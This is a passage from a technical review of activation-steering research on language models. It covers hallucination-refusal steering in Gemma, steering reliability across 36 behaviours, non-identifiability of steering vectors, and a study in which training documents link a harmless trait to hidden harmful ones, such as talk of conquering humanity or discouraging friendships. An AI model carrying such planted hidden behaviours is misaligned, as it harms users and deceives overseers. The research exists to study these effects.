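The main experiment in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested Gemma 2 2B on questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model invented an answer about 70% of the time. Yet a logistic-regression probe on its activations separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards.

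The researchers also computed a difference of means between the two sets of questions. Adding it should have made the model treat more things as non-existent and refuse more often, but the model refused less often.

This failure doesn't contradict Belrose's theorem, whose guarantee covers only predictors that do better than a constant guess on the labels. The paper's refusal direction, which the researchers built from the output weights for words that typically begin refusals, can't do that. Its cosine similarity with the difference of means was −0.06, so questions about invented things scored slightly lower on it, on average, than questions about real ones.

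A hand-picked detection direction did better. The researchers subtracted the output weights for confident opening words such as "The" from those for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". Adding this direction at a strength of 15 reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on the 50 real questions. So a direction that separates the groups can also partly steer this behaviour.

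They then turned this direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested it on new questions. Compared with no steering, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora", and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. They did not compare these results with steering along the unrotated direction. In a preliminary test on 20 invented names, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates of 80–90%, so there is little evidence that the rotation itself helped.

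The results depend heavily on the model. The steering strength that worked was 15 for Gemma 2 2B, 5 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 1 for Llama 3.2 1B, while steering had little effect on the larger Gemma 2 9B. Without steering, the Llama model already refused every question about invented things, although its hand-picked detection and refusal directions were also nearly at right angles. The researchers considered and rejected using the angle between the two directions to predict whether steering would work.

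The best defence of the difference of means is that it may have been tested too late in the model. The successful interventions were at layers 20 to 25 of 26. At layer 25, the model already assigned about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", as its next token, and removing the hand-picked detection component there barely changed this prediction. If the researchers added the difference of means at similar layers, few layers remained to turn a signal that the place is unfamiliar into a refusal. Adding it at several earlier layers would be a fairer test.

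### How separation relates to steering across 36 behaviours

Braun and colleagues studied a less extreme problem, where steering often works on average but fails on many individual examples. Braun's thesis extends the analysis with the same model, layer and datasets, so the two aren't independent evidence.

Each of the 36 datasets contains 1,000 two-choice questions on topics such as the model's personality, political attitudes and willingness to accept changes to its goals. For each dataset, the researchers computed δ from 250 contrast pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. They then added δ at full length while the model answered 500 other questions.

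They measured the result with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. An example moved the wrong way if steering the model towards the behaviour reduced this difference, even if its answer stayed the same.

Steering increased the difference on average, but about a third of all examples moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six datasets that responded least, around half the examples moved the wrong way, so the intended direction did not help predict how steering would affect a given question.

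#### Agreement among the pair differences

Datasets with a higher d′ along δ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way. So did datasets whose pair differences pointed in more similar directions, which Braun and colleagues measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference vector and δ. Both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with steering success, but they also correlated with each other, so they may reflect the same property.

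δ is the average of the pair differences, which partly cancel when they point in different directions, so its length relative to theirs shows how closely their directions agree. If the pair differences all have length L, their average cosine similarity with δ is exactly ‖δ‖/L. In the most steerable datasets, they were about twice as long as δ, which implies an average similarity of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, which implies less than 0.25.

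Because the researchers added δ at its own length, datasets with poor agreement tended to get a weaker push. That could explain why the average effects were smaller, but it doesn't explain well why some examples moved the wrong way. To a first approximation, a weaker push in the same direction shrinks every change without reversing any.

The researchers compared seven kinds of prompt for building the pairs, some of which added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions made the pair differences agree much more closely but did not make steering more reliable. With every kind of prompt, steering moved between 29% and 43% of examples the wrong way.

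This is probably because every positive text contained the same instruction, so its effect appeared in every pair difference, whether or not the differences had anything in common related to the behaviour. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets built in the same way, but high agreement isn't a good reason to choose a prompt format.

The directions from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but datasets that were easy to steer with one direction were usually easy to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the reliability of steering depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour rather than on the wording of the prompts. But all the test questions used the plain format with no instructions, which may have put the other kinds of prompt at a disadvantage.

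#### What the correlation depends on

Measuring d′ on the same activations used to compute δ exaggerates its values. This probably didn't create the correlation, because the exaggeration is proportionally largest for datasets with little real separation, so it makes d′ look more alike across datasets.

Braun also found that in some hard-to-steer datasets, the two classes overlapped along δ but separated completely along the LDA direction. Complete separation is nearly always possible with 1,000 training activations in 4,096 dimensions, so this result doesn't show that the model had a clean representation that δ missed.

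The larger limitation is that the results all come from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, using questions with two answers. Braun describes the findings as correlational and suggests that good separation and reliable steering may both occur because the model represents a behaviour along one consistent direction. Hundia and colleagues found that d′ helps to choose a steering layer in newer models, which makes it more plausible that the pattern is general, but their results for free-text answers were mixed.

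### Testing with small pushes

A researcher can also judge a direction by how the model responds to a very small push, which keeps activations close to their normal values. For a small strength α, the change in an output such as the logit difference is approximately

change ≈ α g(x)·u,

where g(x) is the gradient. It gives the sensitivity of that output to each coordinate of the activation for the prompt x. An example moves the wrong way when g(x)·u is negative.

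The gradient differs between prompts, so a direction can have a good average effect and still be unreliable. Suppose the values of g(x)·u across prompts follow a normal distribution. If a third of them are negative, their mean is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero, compared with 1.9 if 3% are negative. Reporting the spread of responses as well as their average shows how consistent the effect is.

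Small pushes rarely change the text, so the test has to use logits or probabilities. Gemma's code-block markers, for example, stayed in place until the strength passed 2.5. The test also measures only local sensitivity. A direction that has a weak effect under small pushes may have a strong one under larger pushes, and small changes can build up over a long reply. A study that reports only the total change in the logits shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that the response is related to the behaviour.

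### Different directions with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a direction's effects can't show that it is the one the model uses. Their proof assumes that pushes are small enough for the model to respond linearly. Adding αv to an activation then changes all the logits together by αJv, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that contains one gradient for each possible next token. If some vector v₀ has no effect on any logit, then Jv₀ = 0 and

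J(v + v₀) = Jv.

So v and v + v₀ steer identically, and adding any multiple of v₀ gives infinitely many more vectors with the same effect.

In the example at the start of this section, adding (1, 0, 0) or (1, 3, 0) has exactly the same effect on behaviour, because later layers don't respond to the second coordinate. But the two directions give different scores: the activation (0, 2, 0) has a raw projection of 0 on the first and 1.9 on the second. A researcher therefore can't use successful steering to decide which direction to use for measurement.

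Venkatesh and Kurapath computed difference-of-means directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using 50 contrast pairs for each trait. They compared texts steered with each original direction to texts steered with that direction plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Classifiers rated how strongly each text showed the trait. On average, the ratings differed by only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also stayed close at strengths up to 3.

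The added vectors may still have affected the model. There is no reason to expect a random vector to make text consistently more polite, even if it changes the text a lot. The length of the added vectors also matters. If δ has a length of 5, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to it gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to δ, so we would expect similar behaviour.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared logits, with a similar result. They steered with v, with v plus a perpendicular vector of the same length, and with a random vector of the same length. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as far from those produced by v alone as using the random vector did. They take a ratio below 1 as support for their claim.

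A model that was equally sensitive in every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71. This is because the first comparison measures the effect of one added vector, while the second measures the effect of the difference between two vectors at right angles, which is √2 times as long. If the effects on the logits are also roughly at right angles, the reported ratios imply that v changes the logits between 0.9 and 1.9 times as much as a random vector does, so random vectors also have a substantial effect.

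The experiments also don't establish how many directions have no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated this from the directions along which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts. Activations from 200 prompts can vary around their average in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 90% of Qwen's 2,048 dimensions would appear to have no effect, whatever the model did with them. A model could also be very sensitive to a push along a direction in which its activations normally don't vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between these directions and the Jacobian.

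A weaker form of the argument still holds despite these objections. It requires only directions whose effect is too small to notice, rather than exactly zero, and a model with thousands of dimensions probably has many of those. This doesn't make δ arbitrary, because researchers compute it from labelled activations, which determine it uniquely, rather than searching for a vector with the right effect. But it does mean we can't conclude that δ is how the model represents the behaviour just because adding δ produces it.

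### Steering one behaviour and getting another

A direction can also change a behaviour that is not mentioned in its training examples. Hahm and colleagues showed this in Qwen3.5-9B with three invented characters. One is the lover of owls and acacia trees mentioned earlier, another studies quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and the third explains science like a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends.

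After training on documents about these characters, the model showed none of these behaviours without steering. Adding the direction for owls made it name the owl as its favourite animal every time, but also made it prefer acacia trees in up to 60% of its answers. Adding the direction for an interest in quantum mechanics made it talk about conquering humanity in up to 90%, and the rubber-duck direction made it discourage friendships in up to 70%.

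Hahm and colleagues tested whether overlap between the two directions in each pair explained this result. They computed a direction for the second behaviour and removed the part of the first direction that lay along it. Steering with the remainder still produced the second behaviour in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers respectively. In the same model without the training on documents, steering didn't produce the second behaviour.

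These are the highest rates from a search over many layers and strengths, and the effect appeared only in limited ranges of both. The model gave one fixed answer to each question, and the study's standard evaluation has ten questions per behaviour, so each rate probably comes from only ten answers. If so, each change after removing the overlap is a difference of one answer. But chance and selection can't easily explain rates of 60% or more, because the untrained model showed no effect in a similar search.

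The strongest objection is that removing one estimated direction may leave some overlap. If the model represents a preference for acacias along several directions, the owl direction could still contain part of another one. Alternatively, later layers may connect the two preferences because the documents linked them. Instructing the trained model to prefer owls, without any steering, also made it prefer acacias 56% of the time, which fits this second explanation well.

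On either explanation, the fact that adding the owl direction makes the model prefer acacias doesn't show that the direction is an acacia detector. To find out where the acacia preference arises, a researcher could add the owl direction at one layer and score the activations on the acacia direction at each later layer. If those scores stay low at first and then rise, the model is probably deriving the acacia preference from the owl preference.
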